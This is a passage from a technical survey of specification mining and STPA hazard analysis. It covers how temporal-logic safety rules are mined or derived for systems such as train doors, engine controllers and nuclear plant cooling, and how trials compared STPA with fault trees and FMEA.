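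The demonstration uses FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses a grid to a goal and must avoid holes. From two winning games and two losing ones, the tool correctly mined the rule that the player must eventually reach the goal. It also mined the safety rule "never move up", which happened to separate the wins from the losses. A controller built from these rules walked down into a hole. With that failure added to the data, the tool mined a rule to avoid two of the three holes. It mined the right rule only after the next controller fell into the third hole, which no player had visited before.

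This resembles the missing clause about emergencies, and here the remedy was to fall into the hole, which is harmless in a game. With data from 12 winning and 12 losing games, the controllers won on all 50 test boards, including boards with holes in new places. Methods that imitate winning moves won on at most 42 of them, even with 1,000 games to learn from.

Another game, CliffWalking, shows that a mined rule can work poorly on new boards when the training data lack variety. The player has to walk around a cliff, which was always one row high in the training games. The tool mined a rule that kept the player off the bottom row except at the start and the goal. On boards with cliffs of up to three rows, the resulting controllers won 17 of 50 games, whether the tool had learned from 4 games of each kind or from 20. When the training boards also varied, the controllers won all 50.

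LTL's lack of a clock also limits mining. Suppose a passenger sets off an alarm on each of two trains, and each train then stops and opens its doors. The doors open 20 seconds after the alarm on one train and 270 seconds after it on the other. The traces list the same events in the same order, so no LTL formula can distinguish them.

Ho, Krishna and Madnani solve this problem in *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) by creating new propositions. Their tool looks for two events that occur less than c seconds apart in one trace and more than c seconds apart in the other, for some whole number c. It then adds a proposition such as "the doors open within c seconds", discards the times and passes the traces to an ordinary LTL miner. They prove that this method finds a separating formula whenever a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks, could separate the traces. For the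 two trains, nearly any whole number between 20 and 270 would work as c, so these traces alone barely restrict what the deadline should be.

In a case study on a train-gate controller, Ho and colleagues generated normal traces from a known model and faulty ones from a copy without its time limits. From the shorter traces, their tool recovered time limits that matched those in the model. Complete formulas, mined from up to 100 traces of each kind, correctly classified between 65 and 94.48 per cent of 10,000 new traces, half of them faulty. With the longest training traces, accuracy in the tool's more accurate setting fell from 84.70 to 80.86 per cent when the number of traces of each kind rose from 25 to 100. The formulas in that setting contained about 37 operators on average, which is a lot for a reviewer to check.

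### Fitting thresholds, and a fault in a diesel engine

In STL, an engineer often knows the form of a requirement and lacks only the numbers. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models*, mine those numbers from simulations of a controller together with the machine it controls. The user supplies a template such as G(speed < π), with π unknown, and the method then repeats two steps:

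1. Find a tight value of π, one that fits all the traces so far but would fail if it were slightly lower. If the speed stays below 100 it also stays below 101, so the tool can find this value by repeatedly halving the range.
2. Search for a simulation that breaks the resulting formula, a technique known as falsification. If the search succeeds, add the new trace to the collection and return to step 1. If it fails, report the formula.

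For a model of a car with an automatic transmission, this produced the requirement that the speed stays below 155.5 miles per hour and the engine below 4,857 revolutions per minute. The result can depend heavily on how thoroughly the tool searches. With another template, Jin and colleagues mined the shortest time that the transmission stays in second gear. A search from 5 starting points gave 1.05 seconds, but a search from 1,000 gave 0.0586 seconds. The first requirement was therefore false, and it overstated the shortest time by a factor of about 18.

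They then applied the method to an experimental controller for the air supply of a diesel engine, a model with more than 4,000 blocks. With one template, they looked for a limit on how far the air pressure could overshoot its target. The search refuted seven candidate limits and failed to refute the eighth, after 7,000 simulations in 13 hours.

Another template was for the time the pressure takes to settle near its target after a change. After four rounds, the mined settling time was close to the end of the simulation, and the remaining error was still above the tolerance. In the simulation behind this result, the pressure kept swinging back and forth, which engineers call hunting. The designers confirmed that this was a real fault. The cause was a wrong value in a lookup table, and after they corrected it, further mining on a revised model did not find the oscillation again.

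### When the record contains a fault

Mining exposed this fault because people knew roughly how an engine should behave and saw that the mined settling time made no sense. The formula accurately described the simulations. If someone had copied it into the specification, a controller with the wrong table value would have passed verification. The main objection to mining is that it describes what a system does, which may differ from what the system should do.

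The 2002 tool's developers expected this problem. According to *Specification Mining*, a project page about that work, the tool learns from traces because they contain fewer bugs than source code does, and it takes a "vote" on the common behaviour. Voting works well against rare faults such as Metrorail's improper door operations, which ordinary station stops would heavily outvote. But an evacuation in a tunnel is rare too, so a vote would treat it as noise and discard the one trace that shows why the platform rule needs an exception. Voting also can't filter out a fault that is present in every run.

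Labelled accidents are more informative than a vote. In the door example, the incident label keeps the miner from reporting every regularity in the normal traces. Labels can also reveal a missing proposition. At Ealing Broadway, the door system's signals would have looked the same as in a safe departure. If P contains the safe departure and N contains the accident, both sets contain the same trace, so the mining problem has no solution. An auditor who sees this failure learns that the recorded facts cannot express the hazard.

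Methods that learn from undesired traces can only do so after something has gone wrong. Neider and Roy note that collecting these traces can be infeasible or even harmful in areas such as medical devices and self-driving cars. Ho and colleagues plan a version that needs only normal traces, but its data would contain nothing to distinguish a dangerous habit from a good one.

A simulator can produce dangerous runs safely, but someone must still label those runs as safe or dangerous. Jin and colleagues' method skips this step. When its search finds a simulation that breaks the current formula, the method treats the run as acceptable and loosens the formula to fit. This is correct if the requirement was too strict, but if the run shows a fault, the new formula permits that fault. The simulator can also only produce hazards that its builders put into it.

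In *Testing Mined Specifications*, Gabel and Su (2012) propose a way to check mined rules automatically. They call a rule true if the program must follow it to work correctly. Their tool changes the program to break the rule, then runs the program's tests. In one example, a miner had inferred that a program must set a file's "archive" attribute before its "symbolic link" attribute. The tests still passed when the tool reversed the order, so the rule was a coincidence. Another mined rule required a call to "reset" before "execute", and breaking it crashed the program.

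The same idea would work on the train doors. A tester could make the simulated train stop between stations and see whether anyone gets hurt. Opening the doors there would make passengers fall out, but only if the simulation includes passengers who can fall. Gabel and Su admit that judging correctness perfectly would take the complete specification that the miner is meant to find, so they rely on tests instead. If the tests contain no fire, a rule that matters only in a fire will look unnecessary, and the check will reject it.

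Expert review is the remaining defence, and it can take a lot of time. In *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs during Runtime Verification?*, Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues monitored the tests of 200 open-source projects against 17 mined and 182 hand-written specifications, all of them rules for using Java's standard library. The team inspected a random sample of 200 violations of the mined rules and found that 97.89 per cent were false alarms, compared with 82.81 per cent of 652 violations of the hand-written rules. Only 3 of the 17 mined rules helped find a bug. Inspecting the violations and reporting the bugs took about 1,200 hours.

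This is the best available evidence on how precise mined rules are in practice, but it covers only a few rules, all mined by an older tool. A false alarm also doesn't mean the rule is false, since code can break a sensible rule without doing any harm. Even so, an auditor should expect to discard most of the rules this kind of miner produces. Hand-written rules did little better, so part of the problem is that few rules of either kind are worth enforcing everywhere.

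Newer miners do much better on narrower tasks. *Caruca* (2025) mines specifications of shell commands, which are less complex than temporal formulas. Its results matched 52 of 52, 16 of 17 and 18 of 18 hand-made specifications from three existing systems. Comparing the two also revealed weaknesses in the hand-made specifications, which is what an auditor would want. Some held only for the benchmarks that came with their systems. One, for instance, marked the text-search command grep as "always stateless".

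*AgenTest* (2026) mines rules for AI agents from their written instructions, their tool definitions and general knowledge of the field, rather than from traces. Two of its authors checked the 551 resulting rules, with a third person settling disagreements, and judged 88.0 per cent correct. All the rules from tool definitions were correct, compared with 91.2 per cent of those from instructions and 80.6 per cent from general knowledge. General knowledge was the least reliable source, but it is the only one of the three that could suggest a rule about fire for a train whose documents and logs never mention fire.

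## Deriving missing safety clauses with STPA

Hazard analysis systematically applies general knowledge about how people get hurt. The analyst starts with losses, such as a passenger's death, and works back to the system states and commands that could cause them, without assuming the existing specification is correct.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) warn against describing hazards as departures from specified functions, because the functions themselves may be unsafe. A train that burns with its doors shut satisfies G(moving → closed), so an analyst looking for departures from that formula would miss the hazard. An analyst who starts from "passengers die in a fire" will identify the shut doors as a danger within a step or two, regardless of what the formula requires.

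An auditor can therefore do the hazard analysis before reading the specification. As with mined formulas, a solver can then check whether the specification already implies each clause the analysis produces.

### Broken parts and unsafe commands

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1961 for the Minuteman missile. The analyst puts an undesirable event at the top of a diagram and breaks it down into causes, joined by "and" or "or", until the branches end in failures of individual parts. If the event is that doors stay shut in a fire, the branches might end in "the door motor fails" or "the control cable burns through". The tree shows which combinations of failures are enough to cause the event.

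Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the components and the ways each one can fail, then traces the effects on the whole system. For example, a valve that sticks closed leaves the system without water.

Both methods look for failures, and Thomas defines a failure as a component not meeting its own requirements. By that definition, a door controller with no rule about fire has not failed when it keeps the doors shut during a fire. A fault tree that starts from the right loss can still miss this hazard if all its branches end in component failures. Thomas acknowledges that fault trees work very well for physical equipment, but says they depend heavily on what the analyst thinks of. For example, a 1983 tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system omitted the possibility that the air traffic controller does not notice an alert on the screen.

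Accidents can happen even when no part breaks. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev landing in Moscow in 2012 that repeated much of the Warsaw overrun. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the weight switches on the wheels did not register the landing, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots, expecting reverse thrust, commanded high engine power, which pushed the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment.

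STPA treats such accidents as problems of control. Its analyst looks for commands that are dangerous in a particular situation, whether or not anything has broken. (Leveson and Thomas, who developed the method, report that it found more than the older ones in every comparison, a claim that needs independent trials.)

### The four steps

The analysis begins with stakeholders choosing the losses and the analyst describing the hazards as states of the whole system. "Brake failure" is one possible cause of a hazard, and listing it as a hazard this early makes other causes easier to overlook. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, and they ban the word "unsafe" from the descriptions because it adds no explanation. Thomas's three hazards for the train door, introduced earlier, are doors closing on a person, doors open on a moving train or away from a platform, and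 people trapped in an emergency.

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, what they control, and what information comes back. The door controller sends commands to a motor. Sensors report the position of the doors and any obstruction, and other equipment reports the train's motion, its position, and any emergency. From these signals the controller keeps a process model, its internal record of the train's state. Drawing the diagram alone can expose a flaw, such as a controller that has to open the doors in an emergency but receives no emergency signal.

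In the next step the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| The command is unsafe because the controller | Train-door example |
|---|---|
| withholds it | No "open" command during an emergency evacuation |
| gives it | "Open" while the train is moving |
| gives it too early, too late or out of order | "Open" long after an emergency has begun |
| stops it too soon or applies it too long | The doors stop opening partway during an emergency stop |

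Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete", although "applies it too long" joined the list only in 2011, after Thomas's more systematic procedure revealed dangerous commands that earlier analyses had missed. A complete list of categories is also not a complete list of situations. "Open the doors" is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, so analysts have to state the context that makes each unsafe control action dangerous.

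Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could come about or how a safe one might not be carried out. Suppose the controller closes the doors on a passenger because its process model records a clear doorway. The sensor may have failed, its signal may have arrived late, or the designers may never have included a sensor. At Ealing Broadway, the door system did not detect the passenger's hand. Thomas considers why a controller might miss an emergency. Its sensor may have stopped working after years without an emergency, or may be of a type that cannot detect the danger. His remedies include regular testing and a manual emergency lever. A correct "open" command could have no effect if a fire has disabled the door motor.

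Someone writing temporal logic can derive environment assumptions from these scenarios. For example, a clause about "emergency" protects passengers only if that proposition becomes true when there is a fire.

### Sixteen contexts for the train door

To find the dangerous contexts systematically, Thomas lists the relevant variables and goes through their combinations. Motion, platform alignment, emergency and obstruction have two values each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 contexts. He works through only the "open" command, but the same procedure applies to the others.

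The table below applies Thomas's three hazards literally to the "open" and "close" commands. "Both" means that giving the command and withholding it are each unsafe. Withholding "close" matters only if the doors are open. The last column gives the decision about opening that follows from the tables in his thesis.

| Train | Position | Emergency | Doorway | "Open" is unsafe if | "Close" is unsafe if | Thomas's decision |
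|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Aligned | No | Clear | – | – | Either |
| Stopped | Aligned | No | Person | withheld | given | Open |
| Stopped | Aligned | Yes | Clear | withheld | given | Open |
| Stopped | Aligned | Yes | Person | withheld | given | Open |
| Stopped | Away | No | Clear | given | withheld | Do not open |
| Stopped | Away | No | Person | both | both | Do not open |
| Stopped | Away | Yes | Clear | both | both | Open |
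| Stopped | Away | Yes | Person | both | both | Open |
| Moving | Aligned | No | Clear | given | withheld | Do not open |
| Moving | Aligned | No | Person | both | both | Do not open |
| Moving | Aligned | Yes | Clear | both | both | Do not open |
| Moving | Aligned | Yes | Person | both | both | Do not open |
| Moving | Away | No | Clear | given | withheld | Do not open |
| Moving | Away | No | Person | both | both | Do not open |
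| Moving | Away | Yes | Clear | both | both | Do not open |
| Moving | Away | Yes | Person | both | both | Do not open |

To prevent doors from being open in the wrong place, the controller must keep them closed in twelve contexts. To prevent the other two hazards, it must open them in twelve. Nine contexts are in both groups, so the controller has no safe choice there and somebody has to decide which danger is worse.

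Thomas would open the doors of a stopped train in an emergency, even if it isn't at a platform. While the train is moving, he would keep them shut even in an emergency, and he suggests letting passengers escape into the next car while the train brakes to a stop. If the train has stopped away from a platform and someone is caught in the door, but there is no emergency, he would keep the doors shut and have a crew member alerted, because the person might otherwise fall out before help arrives.

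An equally careful analyst could decide that last case differently, as Thomas himself does in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*. In these slides on the same example, he derives a rule that opens the doors of any stopped train if they are closing on someone, with no condition about the platform.

### From the table to LTL

Let OPEN and CLOSE be true at the moments when the controller sends each command. "Obstructed" means that someone is in the doorway. The table, with the decisions from Thomas's thesis, becomes these clauses:

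| Situation | Clause for "open" | Clause for "close" |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | G(moving → ¬OPEN) | G(moving ∧ open → CLOSE) |
| Stopped away from a platform, no emergency | G(stopped ∧ ¬aligned ∧ ¬emergency → ¬OPEN) | G(stopped ∧ ¬aligned ∧ ¬emergency ∧ open → CLOSE) |
| Stopped in an emergency | G(stopped ∧ emergency → OPEN) | G(stopped ∧ emergency → ¬CLOSE) |
| Person in the doorway | G(stopped ∧ aligned ∧ obstructed → OPEN) | G(obstructed → ¬CLOSE) |

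The original formula, G(moving → closed), already covers the moving train in the top row, and the rows below it are new. The original constrains eight of the sixteen contexts. The new set constrains all but one, an ordinary stop at a platform with nobody in the doorway. The new clauses need three propositions that the original formula lacks, so no rearrangement of "moving" and "closed" could have produced them.

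The clauses for "close" still conflict. If someone is standing in the open doorway of a train that is moving, or that has stopped between platforms without an emergency, one clause requires CLOSE and another forbids it. For the stopped train, an engineer could let the controller wait until the doorway is clear. On the moving train, the door controller has no safe command, so the solution has to come from another controller. One constraint Thomas derives is that the train must not be able to start with a door open.

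The original formula describes the position of the doors, whereas the new clauses describe only commands. If the motor ignores CLOSE, a train can travel with its doors open and still satisfy every new clause. An auditor should therefore keep G(moving → closed), or add an assumption about the motor such as G(CLOSE → F[0,3] closed). The repairs proposed earlier for the door controller are versions of these clauses that describe door positions and include deadlines. STPA shows that a deadline is needed but does not supply its length. In Thomas's list, the "open" command in an emergency is unsafe if it comes "more than X seconds" after the train stops, with no value given for X.

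### Thomas's mathematical structure

Thomas writes each hazardous control action as a list of four items, (SC, T, CA, Co), which are the source controller, the type (provided or not provided), the control action and the context. One example is "The door controller provides the open command while the train is moving."

He then defines two functions. HP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if hazard H results when the controller gives the command in that context, and HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if H results when the controller withholds it. The requirements are a third function, R(SC, CA, Co), which is true when the controller must give the command. For every hazard, controller, command and context, R has to satisfy two conditions:

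- HP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬R(SC, CA, Co)
- HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ R(SC, CA, Co)

If HP and HNP are both true in the same context, whether for the same hazard or different ones, no R can satisfy both conditions. This is the conflict test mentioned earlier. Once people have resolved the conflicts, software can generate R.

Software can also list the contexts. In his slides, Thomas adds the position of the doors (including "partially open") and allows "unknown" as a value for every variable, which gives 3⁴ × 4 = 324 contexts for each command. Merging contexts that differ only in an irrelevant variable reduces the work. In his thesis, six rows cover all sixteen contexts for a withheld "open" command.

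Engineers then strike out the harmless combinations. Thomas calls this "essentially a trimming exercise" because the generated list already contains every hazardous action, though this is true only of actions that the chosen variables and values can describe.

HP and HNP record human judgements, so the conflict test is only as reliable as those judgements. Thomas's thesis describes an emergency on a moving train as a conflict, but its table for withheld commands marks every moving context as safe, so the test would report no conflict. In the slides, he marks both opening and not opening the doors as hazardous, and the test finds the conflict.

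A larger example comes from a nuclear power plant, where operators can close a valve on the main steam line to contain a leak. The test flagged all seven contexts in which there was a rupture or leak and the backup cooling was inadequate. Closing the valve would isolate the only working cooling system, but leaving the valve open could spread contamination. Thomas assumed that it might be best to leave the valve open after a steam generator tube ruptured until operators controlled the temperature by other means, and he asked that domain experts review this assumption.

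### Model checking the derived requirements

Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson (2015) use STPA results for verification in *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA*. Analysts derive software requirements with STPA and translate them into LTL. They also work with the designers to draw a state machine of how the controller should behave. The team can then build a model by hand from the state machine or extract one from the program's source code. A model checker explores every state of the model to check whether it satisfies the LTL formulas.

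Their example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the car in front. Four variables gave 72 contexts for the "accelerate" command. The team cut these to 12 by keeping only enough contexts for every pair of values to appear at least once, then to 6 by applying rules about when the system switches off.

This kind of reduction can miss a hazard that depends on three facts at once. For the train door, five well-chosen contexts out of sixteen include every pair of values. But motion, position and emergency can combine in eight ways, so five contexts must leave out at least three of those combinations, possibly including the emergency between platforms.

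The model checker found no violations in the cruise control model. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues explain that they had built the model from the same STPA requirements it was checked against. The result confirms that the model agrees with the requirements but provides no evidence that the requirements are sufficient. Checking a model extracted from existing code would be more informative.

The translation into LTL can also lose a clause. One requirement in the paper forbids the controller to accelerate when the car has reached the safe distance. The formula printed for the refined version is, in shortened form,

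G(speed < desired ∧ distance > safe ∧ cruising ∧ ¬braking → accelerate).

This specification requires acceleration when the road is clear but never forbids it. A controller that always accelerates, even when the car in front is a metre away, satisfies the specification.

### A formula for each kind of unsafe command

Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, automate the translation. Let v be true when the dangerous context holds and a be true when the controller sends the command. They split the two timing categories in half, which makes six types:

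| The command is unsafe if | Formula that rules this out |
|---|---|
| given | G(v → ¬a) |
| withheld | G((¬v ∧ X v) → X((a R v) ∧ F a)) |
| too late | G(¬v → X(v → a)) |
| too early | G((¬v ∧ X v) → ¬a) |
| applied too long | G((v ∧ a) → X(¬v → ¬a)) |
| stopped too soon | G((v ∧ a) → X(¬a → ¬v)) |

R is the "release" operator. The formula a R v means that v stays true up to and including the moment when a becomes true, or forever if a never does. The formulas for "withheld" and "too late" each have an extra clause, omitted here, for runs that begin with the context already true.

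When v is "stopped ∧ emergency" and a is OPEN, the "withheld" formula requires the controller to send OPEN at least once before the emergency ends. This would still allow the doors to open in the last second of a fire, so the specification also needs the "too late" formula, which requires the command as soon as the context begins. The earlier clause G(stopped ∧ emergency → OPEN) is stricter than either, because it requires the command at every moment of the emergency.

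Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had proposed formulas for four of the types, and Petzold and von Hanxleden keep only the one for commands that are unsafe if given. The rejected formula for late commands was

G((v → a) ∧ ¬(v U a)).

Petzold and von Hanxleden point out that the formula rejects some commands that arrive on time. It in fact rejects every command, because v U a is true whenever a is true. If the controller never sends the command, v → a requires that the context never arises, so the formula holds only on trains that never have an emergency.

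A smaller weakness is that their own formula for early commands checks only the last moment before the context begins. A controller could send the command two moments early, stop sending it one moment later, and still satisfy the formula. For the train door, the separate ban on opening while the train is moving would catch this.

Their software builds a behaviour model from the formulas. The model is a state machine with one state for each command and one for no command. If withholding a command is unsafe in some context, the software adds transitions to that command's state that are taken as soon as the context begins. If giving the command is unsafe, it adds a transition out of that state. For commands with a duration, it splits states to track whether the context still holds. Petzold and von Hanxleden prove that the finished model satisfies all the formulas except possibly those for early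 commands, which depend on what happens at the next moment. The proof assumes that no two unsafe control actions contradict each other, so people have to settle conflicts like those in the door table first.

The new door clauses still allow a controller to keep the doors shut at every ordinary station stop. To exclude this, Petzold and von Hanxleden add desired control actions, which state when the controller should or should not send a command to achieve the system's purpose. If OPEN is desired whenever the train is stopped and aligned with a platform, the "withheld" formula requires the controller to send it during each such stop. This adds the liveness property that the safety analysis lacked. Thomas had a similar extension, which defined a function for commands that the system's goals require.

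A revised version, Petzold and von Hanxleden's 2025 *Safe Behavior Model Synthesis*, tries the method on Lego robots. In one case, two trains meet on a single track, dock so that passengers can change trains, and drive back the way they came. The generated model had eleven states and behaved safely in "several scenarios". This shows that the approach can run a working controller, but it is little evidence of how often the approach would miss a hazard.

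Petzold and von Hanxleden acknowledge that no official interpretation of the types exists and that others may read them differently. Their software also generates only the core of a controller. In the cruise control example, developers must add the code that calculates the safe distance. If that code underestimates the distance, the car can follow too closely and still satisfy every formula.

### What the analyst still has to choose

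Automatic translation prevents people from losing a property between the hazard analysis and the formulas. The 2024 paper describes the translation as "ensuring that no property is forgotten", but a property missing from the hazard analysis will be missing from the formulas too.

The analyst first chooses which losses to consider. Thomas's list does not cover people who get out safely and are then struck by another train or electrocuted by a live rail, so his table treats opening the doors between platforms in an emergency as safe, and G(stopped ∧ emergency → OPEN) requires it. If the list included deaths on the track, the analyst would have to consider whether someone should stop other trains and cut the power before the doors open.

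The analyst also chooses which controllers to draw. STPA treats people as controllers, so it can cover an operator who overrides the automatic doors, as at Silver Spring, but only if the operator appears in the diagram. Leveson and Thomas note that control structures do not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire spreads. The diagram would not show that a cable runs past the most likely place for a fire.

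Unnoticed mistakes are most likely in the choice of variables. Thomas says that the method relies on the user to identify them, and as a guide he derives them from the wording of the hazards. For example, "doors close on a person in the doorway" calls for a variable about the doorway. Without that variable, the door table would have eight rows and look just as complete, but no clause would stop the doors from closing on a passenger's hand.

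Even a variable with the right name can be too coarse. "Aligned" describes the whole train, so it does not fit one that has stopped partly in a tunnel, as at Clapham Common. It also omits which side the platform is on. The wrong-side opening at Braddock Road therefore falls under the context of a stopped, aligned train with no emergency and a clear doorway, the only context in which the table does not constrain the controller.

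## Trials comparing hazard analysis methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA finds more hazards than older methods such as fault trees and FMEA. This is hard to test because nobody has a complete list of a system's hazards to check an analyst's findings against. Researchers have instead compared analysts' findings with one another, with an existing safety study, or with flaws discovered after a system entered service.

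### A student experiment in Stuttgart

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA on the software of three systems: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and TCAS, which warns pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft. 21 students were divided at random into three groups of seven. Each group analysed all three systems, using a different method for each, so every system was analysed once with every method. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. At the end of each analysis, the group agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

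Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured "recall", the number of requirements on a group's list divided by the total from all three methods. They also measured coverage, which counts types of requirement (such as those concerning a missing input or a wrong output) in the same way, and the time taken. These are the averages:

| Measure | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
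| Coverage | 0.400 | 0.633 | 0.700 |
| Minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equal. By the usual threshold of 0.05, STPA was significantly more effective than fault trees (p = 0.001) and FMEA (p = 0.021), and FMEA was significantly more effective than fault trees (p = 0.044). STPA also took significantly longer than both. In questionnaires, the students rated how applicable, understandable and easy to use each method was. The only significant difference was that they rated STPA more applicable than FMEA (p = 0.003), although the paper's abstract reports no difference in applicability.

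This is the best-controlled of the comparisons, but it is small, with only three results per method, one for each system. The p-values for effectiveness can be reproduced from the averages and standard deviations for recall. The same calculation for coverage shows no significant difference between STPA and FMEA (p is about 0.6). Making three comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. After a strict correction, which multiplies each p-value by three, only the p-value for STPA's lead over fault trees is below 0.05.

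More strangely, the recall figures add up to exactly 1. The sum would be more than 1 if two groups had found the same requirement and the total had counted it once. The total probably counts duplicates separately, since at least two of the groups analysing a train door would surely have written that it must not open while the train is moving. In that case, "recall" is just each method's share of all the entries, and it does not show whether STPA found anything that the other methods missed. If instead no two groups ever found the same requirement for the same system, an auditor who used only STPA would have missed more than half of the requirements that the students found.

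The score also does not penalise wrong or unnecessary requirements, so a group that works for longer can score higher by writing more of them. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours. Per minute of work, STPA's lead over FMEA in recall falls from 36 per cent to about 10 per cent. However, the time limit may have cut the STPA groups short.

The choice of task also matters to someone looking for omissions. The experiment gave students a description of each system, and its train door controller gets a signal about possible emergencies from an external sensor. The students therefore did not have to work out that a door specification should mention emergencies. Abdulkhaleq was working with Leveson on combining STPA with model checking, so the experimenters had a stake in the method.

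### One collision avoidance system, two methods

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found much less difference. They applied FMEA to a system that warns a driver about an obstacle and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. They compared the findings with a 2014 STPA analysis of the same system and concluded that the two methods "deliver similar analysis results". The comparison is qualitative and covers only one system, so it cannot establish that the methods are equally good in general.

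The version of FMEA they used probably explains part of the result. It covered software as well as hardware, and the causes it considered included interface errors and missed deadlines. One of its failure modes was false activation of the brakes caused by a defect in the software that determines brake pressure. An STPA analyst would record much the same thing as an unsafe control action, a "brake" command given when the road is clear. If an analyst counts a wrong command as a failure, FMEA can identify many of the hazards STPA is meant to find.

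Sulaman and colleagues note that FMEA considers only a single cause of each effect. Its table takes one component failure at a time, so it has no obvious row for a hazard that involves no failure, such as working doors that stay shut during a fire.

FMEA does rank its findings, which STPA does not. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 125. An auditor with little time might welcome such a ranking, but it can bury a rare disaster. With equal detectability, a catastrophic failure that almost never happens (5 × 1) gets the same number as a frequent one with no impact (1 × 5). (The detectability scale as printed also seems to run backwards, since it gives higher scores to failures that existing checks are more likely to catch.)

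### The nuclear industry's search for a method

Nuclear plants have been replacing analogue controls with digital ones, and their owners wanted better ways to analyse the digital controls. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, studied several methods and presented the work to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) committee. In the transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), EPRI's Ray Torok says utility engineers found the traditional methods less effective for digital equipment than they would like.

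Torok also argued that analysts could save effort by starting from the events they want to prevent. An FMEA that starts from components covers many failures that don't affect safety. He guessed that a top-down analysis might reduce a 1,000-page FMEA to 100 pages, but made clear that he did not know.

*Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) reports that EPRI concluded no single method was adequate for digital hazards. In response, Sandia National Laboratories, where Williams and Clark work, developed a combined method. It adds the unsafe commands that STPA identifies to a fault tree as further possible causes.

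Williams and Clark demonstrated this on an invented system that feeds water to two steam generators. They counted cut sets, which are combinations of events sufficient to cause the loss. The ordinary fault tree had 36 and the combined one had 256. This looks like a sevenfold improvement, but the loss occurs only if both generators are lost, so the causes for one multiply with the causes for the other. The totals fit six hardware failures for each generator (6 × 6 = 36) and ten added commands for each (16 × 16 = 256). The published breakdown fits as well:

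| Cut sets made up of | Number | Possible origin |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware failures only | 36 | 6 × 6 |
| One hardware failure and one unsafe command | 120 | 2 × 6 × 10 |
| Unsafe commands only | 100 | 10 × 10 |

If this is right, the number of separate causes rose from 6 to 16 per generator, less than a threefold increase. Adding unsafe commands to a fault tree is still useful, because the original tree had no branch for any of them. But the demonstration comes from the method's developers, and it counts possible combinations without checking which could happen in a real plant.

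### Exercises with the known flaws held back

The NRC later had its own staff try STPA. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, describes eleven sessions with 59 participants, from summer hires to people with more than 20 years' experience. In the workshops, the organisers randomly assigned participants to groups of two to eight and described two real systems from the nuclear industry. Each system had a flaw that professional teams had overlooked and that had led to at least one real event. Participants learned about the flaws and events only after they had handed in their results.

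Every group found real flaws in the design or the requirements. Groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results. In an earlier seminar, participants working alone on another real system also found flaws that its designers and reviewers had missed.

This design has a big advantage over the Stuttgart experiment. The flaws came from events at working plants, so a group could not do well just by writing a long list of unchecked requirements. The groups also did not know about the events, so they could not work backwards from them, as anyone reading about the Warsaw overrun can.

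However, no group analysed the same systems with another method. The original teams had not used STPA, but they also had a whole design to deal with, whereas the NRC groups got a short description, instructions to look for flaws, and an expert to answer questions about STPA. A fresh group using FMEA, or just reading carefully, might have found the same flaws. Thomas also does not say how many known flaws each group missed or how many false ones it reported. Every system in the workshops had a serious flaw, so the exercises could not show what STPA produces for a system without one.

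Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. He cites EPRI's 2013 study as evidence from researchers independent of the method's developers, but the NRC transcript lists a John Thomas among the four people who attended for EPRI. If he is the same person, the study was less independent than the citation suggests.

The NRC participants viewed STPA favourably overall and wrote that it would complement the agency's existing reviews, but they were much more cautious about letting a safety case depend on it. Nuclear regulators worry that one software error could disable several supposedly independent safety systems at once, and one defence is to build those systems to different designs. The Nuclear Energy Institute document NEI 20-07 proposes an alternative that combines STPA with the results of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are.

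The participants considered an applicant who leaves out the differing designs and claims that STPA has identified all significant hazards. They wrote that the NRC had no criteria for judging the competence of the people doing such an analysis, and that its staff did not understand well what affects the quality of the result. They also believed that current verification practice would be inadequate in such a case. Their caution is sensible, because the workshops give some reason to think that STPA finds flaws others missed, but no reason to think it finds all of them.

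### The fuel pool at Loviisa

*Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) evaluated STPA against an existing risk model. Koivisto analysed the backup cooling system for a pool of spent nuclear fuel at the Loviisa power plant in Finland. If the main cooling fails, the water in the pool eventually boils, and operators use the backup to replace what evaporates. Koivisto considered one loss, fuel melting in the pool, and two hazards that could lead to it: the water level falling to the top of the fuel, and a blocked cooling channel.

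The plant's earlier FMEA listed 40 ways in which 27 components could fail, and STPA could identify all of them. STPA also produced scenarios similar to the four operator errors in the risk model, but in more detail. The model has a single probability for the operator failing to recognise that the backup is needed or failing to operate it, while STPA separates such errors by cause. For instance, an operator might connect the pump to an empty tank by following incorrect instructions or the wrong procedure.

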